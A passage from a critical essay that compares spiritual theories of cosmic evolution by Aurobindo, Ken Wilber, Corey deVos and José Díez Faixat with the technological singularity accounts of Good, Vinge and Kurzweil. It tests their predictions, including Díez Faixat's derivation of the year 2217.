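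Aurobindo took people's longing in every age for God, freedom and immortality as evidence that a further stage is coming. He compared this longing to an impulse towards mind that he thought was at work in plants and animals before human beings appeared. Ordinary life contradicts these ideals, but this did not worry him, since a living body made of inert matter would also have looked like a contradiction before one existed. But as far as anyone knows, no organism wanted to reason before brains existed. We call the earlier stages a striving towards mind because we know that mind followed. We don't know what will follow now, and people often long for things that never happen.

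The argument from involution is stronger for consciousness than for life. Since 1914 biochemists have explained much of how living things work through ordinary chemistry, without supposing that life is hidden in carbon atoms. Nobody has given a comparable explanation of why brain activity comes with experience. As Masi notes, this has led several philosophers to revive *panpsychism*, the view that some form of consciousness is present in all matter. One of them is David Chalmers, who also reconstructed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Even if panpsychism is true, it supports only the first half of Aurobindo's account. Consciousness could be present in every atom without developing in any particular direction, and there might be nothing above mind for it to reach.

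### Ascent and descent

Aurobindo thought humanity was a passing stage. In a note from the late 1940s, included in *Essays Divine and Human*, he wrote, "As man arose out of the animal, so out of man superman shall come." By superman he meant a being that lives by supermind, not a ruler over others. He called man a "thinking and living laboratory" who, unlike the animals before him, could knowingly take part in this evolution. He designed integral yoga as the practice for doing so.

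Aurobindo's yoga combines an ascent, in which a person's consciousness rises above the ordinary mind, with a descent, in which the higher consciousness comes down into the person's thoughts, feelings and body. In a letter advising a disciple, Aurobindo wrote that ascent needs sufficient aspiration from every part of the person, including the body, while descent needs a receptive quiet, and that both require complete calm. Older schools of yoga knew the ascent well, and many treated it as the goal because it frees the person from the world, but Aurobindo considered it only half of the work.

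Aurobindo also described a movement inward. He told another correspondent that people have to open the connection between their outer nature and the *psychic being*, his term for a soul that itself evolves, as well as open upward to the divine. Neither opening is complete without the other. He divided the path into three transformations, which he called psychic, spiritual and supramental. In practice, it combines meditation, devotion, daily work and, above all, surrender to the divine, whose force is supposed to do what personal effort cannot.

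The last transformation reaches the body. Aurobindo reasoned that the human body had to differ from earlier animal forms before it could serve a thinking being, so a supramental being would also need a body with new powers. After 1926 he lived in seclusion and worked on this transformation, while Mirra Alfassa, his spiritual partner, ran the ashram. He wanted it for humanity in general rather than for a few adepts.

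The predicted transformation of the body is the part of the theory that outsiders could most easily check. Aurobindo died at 78 and Alfassa at 95, and neither had a body that doctors would have recognised as new. Alfassa declared that the supramental consciousness had descended to earth on 29 February 1956, but no one outside the movement could point to anything that changed that day. Aurobindo gave no date for a transformed humanity, so none of this refutes him, but a century after he set out the theory, its most concrete prediction has no confirmed case.

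### Wilber's levels and quadrants

Ken Wilber began by ranking the levels through which he thinks people develop. *Introduction to Integral Theory and Practice* (Wilber, 2006) lists five basic elements of his mature scheme: *levels*; *quadrants*, four perspectives on anything; *lines*, separate abilities such as reasoning and moral judgement; temporary *states* such as dreaming or meditation; and *types* such as personality types. A person can be far along one line and well behind on another.

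Integral World, a website that publishes criticism of Wilber, sets out the upper levels in a table of his colour-coded stages. With the lower ones added from *The Religion of Tomorrow*, his long book of 2017, the main levels are these:

| Tier | Levels, lowest first |
|---|---|
| First | Archaic, magic, magic-mythic, mythic, rational, pluralistic |
| Second | Holistic, integral |
| Third | Para-mind, meta-mind, overmind, supermind |

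Someone at the mythic level takes the truth from scripture or the group, someone at the rational level wants reasons, and someone at the pluralistic level stresses that other cultures see things differently. Someone at the integral level tries to keep what was useful in all the earlier ones. The evidence is weaker for the higher levels. Psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied how children's reasoning and moral judgement change with age, and their work gives some support to the middle of the scale. Wilber relies mostly on what contemplatives have written about themselves for the third tier.

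Wilber borrowed the terms "overmind" and "supermind" from Aurobindo but uses them differently. For Aurobindo, supermind is the consciousness that created the world, and it has yet to take over life on earth. Integral Life, a website devoted to Wilber's work, describes his supermind as the highest structure of consciousness that has evolved so far, which implies that some people have already reached it. Wilber's supermind is a stage in a person's development and does not require a new body.

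He also separates *waking up*, the direct experience of being one with everything, from *growing up*, the climb through the levels. In his notes on *The Religion of Tomorrow*, Rufus Pollock writes that the emptiness a meditator finds is the same as it ever was, while growing up has evolved. A medieval monk could therefore be fully awake and still believe that heretics should be burned. This distinction explains how people with profound spiritual experiences can behave badly. It also means that spiritual experience alone doesn't show that someone has reached a high level.

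The quadrants come from asking whether something is an individual or a group, and whether one is looking at it from the inside or the outside. According to *An Overview of Integral Theory*, Wilber introduced them in *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995). When a woman learns to read, marks on a page start to mean something to her, which is the inside of the individual, and connections in her brain change, which is the outside. She also joins a group of people who share stories and references, which is the inside of the group, and she depends on schools and printing presses, which are its outside. Wilber holds that every advance has all four sides and that none of them can be reduced to the others.

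Wilber holds that even the simplest things have an inside. In the passage that Pollock quotes, Wilber traces this inside from *prehension*, a faint registering of the surroundings, through sensation, emotion and concepts, up towards supermind. On Integral World, the Dutch writer Frank Visser interprets this as the view that mind and body are two aspects of one reality, which Wilber calls "an underlying Wholeness". Visser then asks what that wholeness could be.

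### A singularity in all four quadrants

Corey deVos, who edits Integral Life, applied the quadrants to the technological singularity in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2016). His essay, published on Integral Life, compares exponential growth to grains of rice that double on each of a chessboard's 64 squares and become hard to ignore about halfway across. DeVos calculates that computing had its thirty-second doubling around 2000 if one counts from the transistor, or 2006 if one counts from the integrated circuit, and that we are now on the second half of the board. But the halfway point depends on where one starts counting, and there is no reason to assume that technology will double exactly 64 times.

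What is new is his claim that change is speeding up in all four quadrants, each of which gets a future beginning with "post":

| Quadrant | Name of its future | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, outside | Post-humanism | Bodies that combine living tissue with machines |
| Group, outside | Post-scarcity | Robots, AI and nanotechnology that could meet everyone's basic needs |
| Group, inside | Post-irony | A sincere culture that values what was good in earlier ones |
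| Individual, inside | Post-metaphysics | People acting less from fear, and a better understanding of consciousness |

Wilber himself drew on deVos's list of coming technologies for a conference keynote.

For the two outer quadrants, deVos relies on the trends that Kurzweil made familiar. For culture, he gives a series of dates: magical cultures arose about 50,000 years ago, mythic ones 5,000 years ago, rational culture 500 years ago and pluralistic culture 50 years ago. He calls these figures very loose, but each is exactly a tenth of the one before. If the series continued, the next culture would have arisen five years before his essay, in about 2011, and infinitely many more would have followed by 2016. The bias that affects lists of cosmic milestones probably explains this pattern too. He gives no measurements for the individual's inner life. His "conscious Singularity" is a new stage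 of development together with a better theory of consciousness, and either could arrive slowly.

DeVos's warning is more persuasive than his curve. He writes that technology does not determine how people use it, and that sophisticated inventions end up in the hands of people with much cruder values. Nazis use the internet, as do scholars. He thinks that anyone clever enough to build a nuclear bomb would be the least willing to set it off, provided their values had kept up with their intelligence. That condition matters, because in June 1945 a panel of leading scientists from the American bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb militarily. DeVos could answer that their values had not kept up, but then his rule would be true by definition and could not help predict who will misuse a technology.

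DeVos concludes that without matching changes in culture and consciousness, the technological singularity would not be a singularity at all, only "a world-devouring monster at the end of history". Many people with no interest in Wilber would accept something like this as a statement about what would be good, but it is doubtful as a prediction. Good's loop needs machines that can design better machines, and none of its steps requires anyone to become wiser. DeVos's own worry also assumes that the quadrants can develop at different rates, since there would be no gap to fear if inner development always kept pace with technology. The claim that every advance has four sides is therefore safest as a reminder to look at all four, and it gives little reason to expect them to advance together.

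DeVos is more careful about machine consciousness than many people who write about AI. He notes that his laptop could beat him at chess without being aware that it had won, and he leaves open whether algorithms could ever produce awareness. Later events partly bear him out. In 2026 AI systems settled famous problems in mathematics while nobody knew whether they experienced anything, so AI can evidently become highly capable before anyone settles whether it is conscious. Elsewhere deVos uses "singularity" so broadly that the term loses its meaning. He tells the reader, "You are the singularity," and says that anyone even vaguely interested in such conversations is already taking part in it.

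AI soon made the subject more urgent. In *Ontological Shock*, a discussion recorded about six months after the release of ChatGPT, Smith, Alderman and deVos (2023) expected changes to civilization within a few years. One speaker admitted feeling at the edge of his capacity and thought that integral thinkers, like everyone else, would have to improve. This is honest, but it also suggests that a map of all four quadrants had not helped its users foresee much of what was coming. *The Magic Mirror*, another programme from Integral Life, is more practical. It warns against handing one's thinking over to AI and against seeing one's own feelings reflected in it, and it recommends AI as a partner for practising discernment. Readers can judge whether that advice helps without accepting any theory of where evolution is going.

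### Evolution without a ladder

Medawar's objection to Teilhard, that evolution has no main direction, also applies to Aurobindo and Wilber, since both their accounts depend on evolution tending towards consciousness. Mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs, and natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring in current conditions. Sometimes that means a larger brain, but cavefish have lost their eyes and tapeworms have lost their guts. A young sea squirt has a simple brain while it swims, and breaks most of it down after settling on a rock.

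In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how life could have produced animals far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago without any drive towards complexity. Life began near the lowest complexity that a living thing can have, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Suppose a lineage starts at zero and at each step is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of complexity, except at zero, where it can only gain. After 100 steps the average lineage is at about 8, and after 10,000 steps at about 80. A few are much higher. The most common position is still close to zero, which fits a world in which most organisms are bacteria. Someone looking back from the end of one of the highest lineages would see what looks like directed progress, although above zero gains were no more likely than losses. This argument shows why a rise in complexity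 is poor evidence of a purpose, but it does not explain why any animal is conscious.

Visser, who wrote a sympathetic book about Wilber before becoming one of his most persistent critics, objects that Wilber gets the biology wrong and then fills the gap in his explanation with a spiritual drive called Eros. Visser's main example is a passage in *A Brief History of Everything* (1996). In it, Wilber argued that half a wing is useless, so the hundred or so mutations needed to turn a leg into a wing would have to happen all at once, and in a mate as well.

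A hundred mutations can accumulate one after another. Having them all occur together would take a miracle, since if each had a chance of one in a million, the combined chance would be one in 10^600. If each one instead turns up once per generation somewhere in a population of a million and gives its owner a 1% advantage, most will die out by chance while they are rare, but about one in fifty will spread. A successful mutation therefore appears after about fifty generations and needs roughly three thousand more to reach nearly everyone. At that rate, a hundred take about 300,000 generations, which is a short time in the history of life. The first mutant doesn't need a matching mate, because its offspring inherit the change. Each step does have to be useful, and partial wings are useful to partridge chicks, which flap theirs to run up steep slopes long before they can fly.

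Wilber replied that his critics were quoting passages he had simplified for general readers. He accepted that leading biologists do not believe in a spiritual drive, but maintained that chance and selection alone cannot account for what evolution has produced, and that the universe has a tendency to organise itself. Matter does organise itself in some conditions. For example, snowflakes grow six arms because of how water molecules fit together. But snowflakes have no tendency to become anything more, whereas Eros, Wilber's name for the spiritual drive, is supposed to keep lifting things to higher levels.

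### The appeal to contemplative experience

A better defence is that the claim is spiritual rather than biological. Masi argues that Aurobindo's view includes Darwin's theory and adds a dimension to it. Biologists describe how bodies and genes change, while Aurobindo describes a spirit that unfolds through those changes towards a goal. Masi calls Aurobindo a "mystic empiricist" because he recorded his inner experiments in a diary, and says that no one can fully grasp his meaning through analysis alone.

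This prevents biology from refuting the theory. But if the theory fits any fossil record, including one in which brains had never evolved, the actual fossil record is no evidence for it. *The Life Divine* uses the appearance of life and mind as a reason to expect supermind, and Wilber presents his levels as a continuation of the same history. Aurobindo and Wilber would have to give up that argument and rely on contemplative experience alone.

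Contemplatives disagree about what their experience means. Shankara, the medieval Vedanta philosopher, concluded that only a silent, inactive self is real and that the many things of the world are an illusion. Aurobindo knew that tradition thoroughly, practised much of what it taught, and concluded that matter is real and worth transforming. Both positions have long and serious practice behind them, so practice cannot decide between them. Looking inward also seems unlikely to reveal what happened on earth over four billion years, or what kind of creature will live here next.

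Wilber's third tier has a related problem. In his later work he stopped describing the higher levels as fixed features of reality and called them "Kosmic habits", which become more established as more people live at those levels. In *Participation, metaphysics, and enlightenment*, a critique from within the study of spirituality, Ferrer (2015) questions whether these habits are universal or belong to particular cultures. Researchers could partly test this by following meditators from unrelated traditions who have never read Wilber or Aurobindo, to see whether they pass through the same levels in the same order.

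## José Díez Faixat's final Singularity of 2217

José Díez Faixat, a Spanish architect and independent researcher, expects cosmic evolution to end around the year 2217. He calls this the final Singularity, or Singularity Ω, and describes it as an implosion of consciousness in which people discover that they were never separate from one another or from the world. Teilhard and Aurobindo, who inspired him, gave no dates, but Díez Faixat calculates his date from a simple rule that other people can check.

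Díez Faixat thought of the rule in January 1981. He worked on it alone for years, until the systems theorist Ervin Laszlo invited him to write "A Hypothesis on the Rhythm of Becoming", which the journal *World Futures* published in 1993. He later used the upper levels of Ken Wilber's scale of human development to describe the stages still to come.

### Energy at one end, consciousness at the other

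Díez Faixat (2022), in *Non-Dual Singularity*, begins by observing that opposites come in pairs, such as sound and silence or subject and object. He infers that each pair is two sides of something that comes before the division. He calls this non-dual ground the Void and believes that physicists study it as the quantum vacuum while contemplatives experience it as emptiness.

In Díez Faixat's account, the Void cannot see itself because it contains no subject to look and no object to look at. It therefore has to divide, at least in appearance, as 0 can become +1 and −1, which still add up to 0. One pole, mainly energy, appeared as the explosion of the Big Bang, and the other, mainly consciousness, is the implosion due in 2217. Evolution climbs in order through the levels between them, which range from much energy and little consciousness to the reverse.

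Díez Faixat holds that the beginning and the end must both exist from the start, so the end does not result from the beginning. He borrows a comparison from Alan Watts, a British writer on Zen, who pointed out that no current flows from one end of a wire until the other end has a terminal. In his view, the time between the beginning and the end is ultimately an illusion, and everything happens in a single "Now". He cites as support the transactional interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which an event is a "handshake" between a wave that travels forward in time and one that travels back.

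Physics supports Díez Faixat's argument less than he thinks. The quantum vacuum is the lowest-energy state of physical fields, while a meditator's emptiness is an experience without objects. They might have a common source, but neither description implies one. The transactional interpretation makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics and concerns single events, such as an atom absorbing light, so it doesn't imply that history is heading toward a final state. Díez Faixat also writes that the final pole has practically no energy, but he can hardly mean energy in the physicist's sense, since the sun will still be shining in 2217.

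### Thirds of a guitar string

The timetable comes from music. A guitar string has fixed ends, so it can vibrate as a whole or in two, three or four equal parts, but not in three and a half. If the whole string gives C, half of it gives C an octave higher, and a third gives a new note, G. A third of that third gives D, and further thirds give A, E, B and F sharp. The next note is C sharp, where the same sequence starts again a semitone higher.

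In *Beyond Darwin*, Díez Faixat treats the whole of time as the string. For the first two thirds, from the Big Bang to the formation of the solar system, novelty appears at a slowing pace. After that the pace quickens, because each new cycle of evolution fits into the last third of the one before. Every cycle has two nodes, one a third of the way through and the other two thirds. Something new appears faintly at the start of a cycle, takes its first definite form around the first node and matures at the second, where the next cycle begins. Seven cycles make a series, just as seven notes make a scale. Series A covers life, series B the human mind, and series C what he calls intellect or soul.

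A real string vibrating in nine parts has eight evenly spaced nodes between its ends. The acceleration in Díez Faixat's scheme appears only because he takes each new third from the same end of the string. In *Some False Notes*, Frank Visser, the Dutch critic of Wilber, asks more basic questions about why a standing wave should determine when new species can arise, and how a pattern in space can explain an order in time.

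Díez Faixat's best precedent for his idea that something vibrates in history is the atom. Physicists could not explain why atoms absorb energy only in fixed amounts until Erwin Schrödinger described electrons as standing waves. But Díez Faixat has no equation for whatever is vibrating in history, whereas Schrödinger's wave equation gave frequencies that people could measure.

Díez Faixat also needs ordinary evolutionary theory to fail, because otherwise the wave would have nothing to explain. He writes that Darwin found it absurd to imagine that natural selection had produced the eye. As Visser points out, Darwin immediately added that the difficulty was not real if there had been a series of simpler eyes, each useful to its owner. Biologists have since found good examples of such eyes.

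### The stages and their dates

Díez Faixat places the present in cycle C-2, which began in 1909 with about 308 years left. A third of that, 103 years, will remain in 2114, then 34 in 2183, and so on until nothing remains in 2217. Multiplying by three instead of dividing gives the earlier cycles:

| Cycle | Start | Years left | First node | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-6 | about 6090 BC | 8,303 | about 3320 BC | Ancient civilizations |
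| B-7 | about 551 BC | 2,768 | AD 371 | Middle Ages |
| C-1 | 1294 | 923 | 1602 | Modern Age |
| C-2 | 1909 | 308 | 2012 | Postmodern Age |
| C-3 | 2114 | 103 | 2148 | Holistic mind |
| C-4 | 2183 | 34 | 2194 | Integral mind |
| C-5 | 2205 | 11 | 2209 | Para-mind |
| C-6 | 2213 | 4 | 2214 | Meta-mind |
| C-7 | 2215 | 1.3 | 2216 | Overmind |

The pattern continues past C-7, which ends about five months before the final date. Two more complete series of seven cycles, which Díez Faixat does not name, would fit into those months with less than three seconds left over.

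Some of the historical dates fit well. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia at about the first node of B-6, and 551 BC is the traditional year of Confucius's birth, in the century of the Buddha and the first Greek philosophers. But a cycle for the Middle Ages that starts in 551 BC includes all of classical Greece and Rome. Díez Faixat would answer that a cycle only takes shape at its first node. For the Middle Ages that node is AD 371, when he sees the philosophy of the Church Fathers emerging, and the cycle matures in 1294 with the scholastic philosophers. Historians usually put the Middle Ages between about 500 and 1500, so both dates are still more than a century off. The same rule puts the first definite form of postmodern culture in 2012, decades after most of the philosophers called postmodern had done their main work.

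The earlier cycles can be compared with conventional dates:

| Event | Díez Faixat's pattern | Conventional date |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bang | 13.24 billion years ago | 13.79 billion |
| Solar system | 4.41 billion | 4.57 billion |
| First vertebrates | 490 million | about 520 million |
| First apes | 18 million | about 25 million |
| First hominids | 6 million | 6 to 7 million |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | about 2.8 million |
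| *Homo sapiens* | about 150,000 | about 300,000 |
| Settled farming | about 6090 BC | from about 9500 BC |
| Writing | about 3320 BC | about 3300 BC |
| First philosophers | about 551 BC | sixth and fifth centuries BC |

The ten events in the table fit the rule about as closely as random events would. If one counts both the starts and the first nodes, the time left before 2217 shrinks by a third, then by half, then by a third again. These points are so close together on a logarithmic scale that no event can miss the nearest one by a factor of more than about 1.4. Events scattered at random on that scale would miss by a factor of about 1.16 on average, which is also roughly the average for the ten events.

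Ten events are a small sample, and new fossils may change some of the dates. Still, the apes, the first *Homo* and the start of farming all fall almost as far from the nearest node as they could. So does the Permian extinction, the greatest in the history of animals, which happened about 252 million years ago, between the nodes at 327 million and 163 million. Díez Faixat counts the expansion of reptiles after this extinction as a success for his scheme, because evolution was then "approaching" the node at 163 million.

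### Where the year 2217 comes from

Díez Faixat writes in the addendum *Integral Singularity* that two dates are enough to define the whole pattern. He takes the Big Bang, about 13.5 billion years ago, as the beginning, and the formation of the solar system, about 4.5 billion years ago, as the point two thirds of the way along.

These dates do not give 2217. On his figures, the solar system formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If that is two thirds of the total, the total is 13.5 billion years and the end is now, with a rounding error of many millions of years. With the measured ages, 13.787 billion years for the universe and 4.567 billion for the solar system, the first two thirds took 9.22 billion years and the total is 13.83 billion. That puts the end about 43 million years in the future, plus or minus about 10 million, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the age of the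 universe.

Dating the end to within a year by this method would require knowing the date of the Big Bang to within two years, or that of the solar system to within eight months, even if the other date were exact. The calculation also fails in reverse, because starting from 2217 and multiplying by three puts the Big Bang 13.24 billion years ago, which is wrong by more than 25 times the measurement's margin of error.

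The solar system did form almost exactly two thirds of the way from the Big Bang to the present, and this coincidence puts the end close to the present by cosmic standards. It is fairly weak evidence, though, because Díez Faixat could have chosen the first stars, the formation of our galaxy or the oldest traces of life instead.

The year must therefore come from recent history. In *Beyond Darwin* Díez Faixat writes that a few key dates are enough to start "focusing" the framework on the facts, but he does not appear to state which ones he used to set the final year. Two of his dates are enough to calculate it. He puts the birth of philosophy in 550 BC and the crisis of classical physics in about 1910, two cycles later. The time left before the end has to shrink ninefold between them, so the end falls at (9 × 1910 + 550)/8, or 2217. He may have used other dates, since any two from his table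 would give nearly the same year.

The result depends on which events one considers important. If a historian starts the postmodern age with the protests of 1968 instead of the physics of 1910, the end moves from 2217 to 2283, and the nodes after 550 BC move to 394, 1338 and 1653. These are close to the final division of the Roman Empire in 395, the arrival of the Black Death in 1347 and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which textbooks often treat as the start of the modern system of states. This timetable seems at least as convincing as the original.

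Other authors who extrapolate from cosmic milestones put the end one or two centuries earlier, and Díez Faixat asks in *Non-Dual Singularity* what difference that makes after a journey of 13.5 billion years. By his own rule it makes a great difference, because an end in 2027 would require infinitely many stages to pass in the next few months, while an end in 2217 would mean that no new stage begins before 2114.

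### The same pattern in one life

In his second test, Díez Faixat applies the pattern to a single person. The Canadian psychiatrist Richard Bucke reported that a spontaneous sense of unity with the universe, which he called "cosmic consciousness", tends to occur at about age 34. Cycle C-4 lasts 34.17 years, so Díez Faixat uses it to model a complete human life. The first two thirds lead outward to a mature ego at about age 22, and the last third leads back towards enlightenment.

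On the outward path, each stage ends when the person is 1.5 times as old as at the end of the stage before. The ages he gives fit this rule if the clock starts about six weeks before conception:

| Stage | Age in the pattern |
|---|---|
| First awareness of the body | birth to 6 months |
| Mental images | 1.1 to 2.1 years |
| Language and symbols | 2.1 to 3.6 years |
| Concrete reasoning | 5.9 to 9.3 years |
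| Start of abstract reasoning | 9.3 to 14.3 years |
| Mature ego | 21.9 years |
| Pluralistic mind | 29.5 to 32 years |
| Full realization | about 33 years |

The childhood ages agree reasonably well with developmental psychology. Piaget put the start of concrete reasoning at about seven and abstract reasoning at about twelve, and both fall within the right bands. But many other rules would also fit, because the bands are several years wide and children develop quickly at first and more slowly later.

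Díez Faixat predicts that the pattern reverses after age 22 and development speeds up. This claim is more unusual and has much less evidence behind it. Most people do not go through three new forms of thinking between 22 and 33, and few report enlightenment at any age. Díez Faixat expects enlightenment to become generally available only around 2217, when people of about 33 will be able to attain "full spiritual realization".

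He thinks the agreement between the two tests confirms an old idea, that each person's development repeats the history of the species. The embryos of related animals do look alike for a while, and human embryos briefly have tails. These similarities are evidence of common ancestry, but they are no reason to expect childhood and the history of the universe to follow the same mathematical rhythm.

### His replies to the charge of selection

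Díez Faixat answers two of the usual objections to lists of milestones. To the objection that he chose data that suit him, he replies that he took complete series of stages, "in block", from any basic textbook. For the biological part, he used the groups to which human beings belong: animals, chordates, mammals, primates, hominids and the genus *Homo*.

This is a better defense than most such lists have, because biologists chose the ranks long before he needed them. But only the timing counts as evidence, since each group lies inside the one before it and could not have appeared earlier. There are also only six of these ranks, from kingdom to genus, and he has seven cycles to fill, so he adds a superfamily, the apes, between the primates and the hominids. Biologists use many other intermediate ranks, which he leaves out.

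Díez Faixat is looser still when he matches the cycles to the seven chakras, the centres of energy that Indian tradition places along the spine. The third chakra concerns power and domination, and he finds these in the third cycle of life because it ended with the expansion of the dinosaurs. Dinosaurs are not our ancestors, although he says he keeps strictly to the human line. The fourth chakra concerns love, and for that cycle he returns to the mammals.

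The other objection is that change only seems to accelerate because people know more about recent times. Díez Faixat replies that early humans made the same stone tools for more than a million years, whereas the last century transformed almost every part of life. He is right, and the contrast is clear without a list of milestones. But the example shows only that change has become faster, which would also be true if each stage were half as long as the last, or if the acceleration were about to end.

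### Why he thinks machines cannot be conscious

Díez Faixat rejects the idea that a machine could become conscious. He thinks consciousness is present from the beginning, not produced by brains, and that living things express more of it as they become more complex. A human being contains atoms, molecules and cells, and also carries the inheritance of the first chordates, mammals, primates and early humans. He holds that the highest levels of consciousness can appear only in a being that has all the lower ones. Without the molecules, for example, everything above them would collapse.

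Díez Faixat argues that a computer has atoms and molecules but none of the later steps, so it can imitate logical thought while having only the faint consciousness of basic matter. He compares it to a book or a television, which can give people ideas and feelings without having any itself. He therefore considers it naive to hope for immortality by transferring a mind to a machine.

The example of the molecules proves little, because removing them would destroy the computer too. The dispute is about the later steps. An octopus, for instance, is neither a chordate nor a mammal, and its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Yet it learns, solves problems and behaves as if it can feel pain. If consciousness required the steps in our ancestry, an octopus should have very little of it.

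Díez Faixat could say that octopuses have gone through equivalent steps in their own way. He suspects that life on other planets has reached the same levels through very different forms. But if different forms can reach the same levels, he has to explain why a machine cannot. He might insist that each level has to grow out of the one before, which happens in evolution but not in a factory. An engineer could still ask why a thing's history should matter if its present structure is the same, and Díez Faixat's theory has no clear answer.

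### Kurzweil's awakening and Smart's inner space

Díez Faixat considers 2045 too early for the real singularity because he sees Kurzweil's billionfold increase in computing power as only quantitative. He is more interested in Kurzweil's sixth epoch, when the universe "wakes up". By his account, Kurzweil thought this could happen before the end of the twenty-second century. Díez Faixat concludes that this awakening is the true culmination of Kurzweil's theory, and that it agrees with his own final singularity in both date and content.

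Kurzweil's similar date is weak support for Díez Faixat's prediction of 2217, since intelligence could not spread through the universe by 2200 without a way around the speed of light, which Kurzweil hoped for. The two writers agree even less about what will happen. Kurzweil's universe wakes up because machine intelligence has filled it, but Díez Faixat denies that machines can be conscious, so he can accept Kurzweil's date only by predicting a different event.

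He also finds the plan of spreading through space too optimistic. He explains why we have seen no other civilizations doing it, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, with the American futurist John Smart's *transcension hypothesis*, which holds that advanced civilizations go inward instead. As Díez Faixat explains it, Smart observes that the most complex systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each piece of work. A civilization that continued this trend would shrink its computers towards the smallest scales that physics allows and end up in something like a black hole, disappearing from outside view. It might even become the seed of another universe, carrying what it had learned.

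Díez Faixat thinks this describes his own story from the outside. In his version, consciousness withdraws from one level after another until it becomes a pure witness of everything since the Big Bang. The witness then falls back into the timeless ground, and what it has gathered becomes the seed of a new universe.

Smart's hypothesis would explain the silence only if nearly every civilization goes inward, since a single one that sent machines across its galaxy could be enough to undermine the explanation. Making computers smaller is also very different from making black holes. The Earth would have to shrink to less than two centimetres across to become one, whereas chips have improved because engineers put more components on them, and the silicon itself is no denser than it was. Even if a civilization did enter a black hole, the location of its computers would not show that anyone had become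 enlightened.

To link computing with his date, Díez Faixat quotes an email from the computer scientist Jason Resch. Resch estimates that computers could become about 10^34 times faster before reaching a physical limit. That is about 112 doublings, which would take roughly 170 to 220 years at one doubling every 18 to 24 months. The year 2217 falls within this range, but the range spans half a century, and the estimate assumes that the present pace continues until the limit is reached. Speed would also stop improving at the limit, whereas Díez Faixat expects creativity to become infinite.

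### Technology in a supporting role

Although he denies consciousness to machines, Díez Faixat sees uses for them in all four of Wilber's quadrants. He expects bionics and gene therapy to extend people's bodies, and robots and AI to help provide everyone with food, health care, housing and free time. Communication networks could encourage shared values and a sense of belonging to one world. For the inner life of individuals, he mentions devices that produce the brain waves typical of meditation, and hopes AI researchers will find ways to help people through the higher stages.

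Díez Faixat quotes Wilber's prediction of a "development accelerator", a system of tiny transmitters that would connect brains to the cloud and bring people to complete enlightenment. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable, because the device could accelerate development only if the timetable could change. If it worked in 2080, for example, humanity would reach the final Singularity more than a century early, and Díez Faixat's pattern would be wrong.

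The same difficulty applies to disasters. Díez Faixat believes the rhythm has continued through meteorites, ice ages, plagues and world wars, and sees no reason for it to stop now. Visser asks whether the impact that killed the dinosaurs also followed a "Cosmic Metronome". We would not be here to list the earlier disasters if our ancestors had not survived them, so their survival does not show that we will survive the next one.

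In 2022 Díez Faixat also considered a milder outcome, in which some individuals and groups reach the Void while everyone else begins a long period of slower change. He suggested that he and those who expect a slowdown, such as Modis and Korotayev, could then both be right. This would make the final date almost impossible to test, because he could still say that some people had reached the Void even if 2217 turned out to be an ordinary year.

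## Where the technological and spiritual accounts agree and differ

All six main authors expect minds far above those of people today. They disagree about whose minds these will be and how much anyone can know about them in advance.

| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | Teilhard | Aurobindo | Díez Faixat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What increases | Machine intelligence | Intelligence, in machines or amplified people | Computing power, and intelligence with it | Complexity and consciousness together | Consciousness | Consciousness, as energy recedes |
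| What drives it | Machines that design better machines | Better hardware, and competition to use it | Each technology helps to build the next | An inner energy, and the attraction of Omega | Spirit hidden in matter | Tension between two poles that exist from the start |
| Who or what changes | Machines, which leave people behind | Machines, networks or people | People who merge with machines, then the universe | Humanity as a whole | People, including their bodies | Humanity as a whole |
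| Is the end fixed in advance? | No, it follows only if someone builds the first machine | No, but nobody can stop it if it is possible | The direction is | Yes | Yes, though people can help it along | Yes, with its date |
| Date | Probably before 2000 | 2005–2030 | 2045 | None, perhaps millions of years away | None | 2217 |
| What people can know of the aftermath | Good says little about it | Analogies only | An outline, without confidence | Persons survive, united with God | Life guided by direct knowledge of the truth | Nobody was ever separate, but only experience conveys this |
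| What would count against it | AI does the research and progress still fails to speed up | Hardware stalls, or superhuman AI leaves the future as predictable as before | Computing stops getting cheaper, or no merger by 2045 | Human extinction | Nothing with a deadline | An ordinary 2217 |

The bottom row of the table depends largely on the top one. Engineers can measure how well a machine designs chips or proves theorems, so Good, Vinge and Kurzweil make claims that evidence could show to be wrong. Nobody has a unit for consciousness, so Díez Faixat's account is testable mainly because he added a date. He has since allowed for an outcome in which a few people reach the end while everyone else carries on.

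Good describes only what would follow if someone built the first ultraintelligent machine, while Teilhard and Díez Faixat hold that the end already exists and that humanity will reach it. If a plague killed everyone next year, Teilhard and Díez Faixat would be wrong, but Good's argument would be unaffected. The difference also affects what people have reason to do. Someone who accepts Good's argument can still try to prevent the explosion, or delay it until the machines are safe, but if Díez Faixat is right, nobody can change even the year when the end comes.

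The writers also disagree about whether the change is good. The three spiritual writers hold that higher consciousness brings love or unity, so more of it is better. Good's argument doesn't tie intelligence to kindness, so he added the proviso about a docile machine. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and thought it might not be the most frightening one. Kurzweil is closer to the spiritual writers on this point, since he counts love and beauty among the things that evolution increases.

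Díez Faixat sees more agreement than this. He writes that the Great Chain of Being, a traditional ranking of everything that exists, basically coincides with Kurzweil's epochs and Teilhard's spheres:

| Great Chain of Being | Kurzweil | Teilhard |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Physics and chemistry | Cosmosphere |
| Life | Biology | Biosphere |
| Mind | Brains | Noosphere |
| Intellect | Technology | Pneumosphere, the sphere of spirit |
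| Spirit | Merger of people and machines | Omega Point |

The first three rows match because in any history of the universe, matter comes before life and life before minds. After that the match looks forced. The fourth row puts hard drives beside a sphere of spirit, and the fifth puts a link between brains and computers beside union with God. Díez Faixat has particular reason to doubt the fifth row, because he thinks a computer has only the faint consciousness of basic matter. The list also omits Kurzweil's sixth epoch, which Díez Faixat elsewhere calls the true culmination of the theory.

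### Performance without feeling

Each step in Good's loop is something a machine does. An engineer can test whether a new machine is better than the one that designed it, without asking whether the older machine felt anything.

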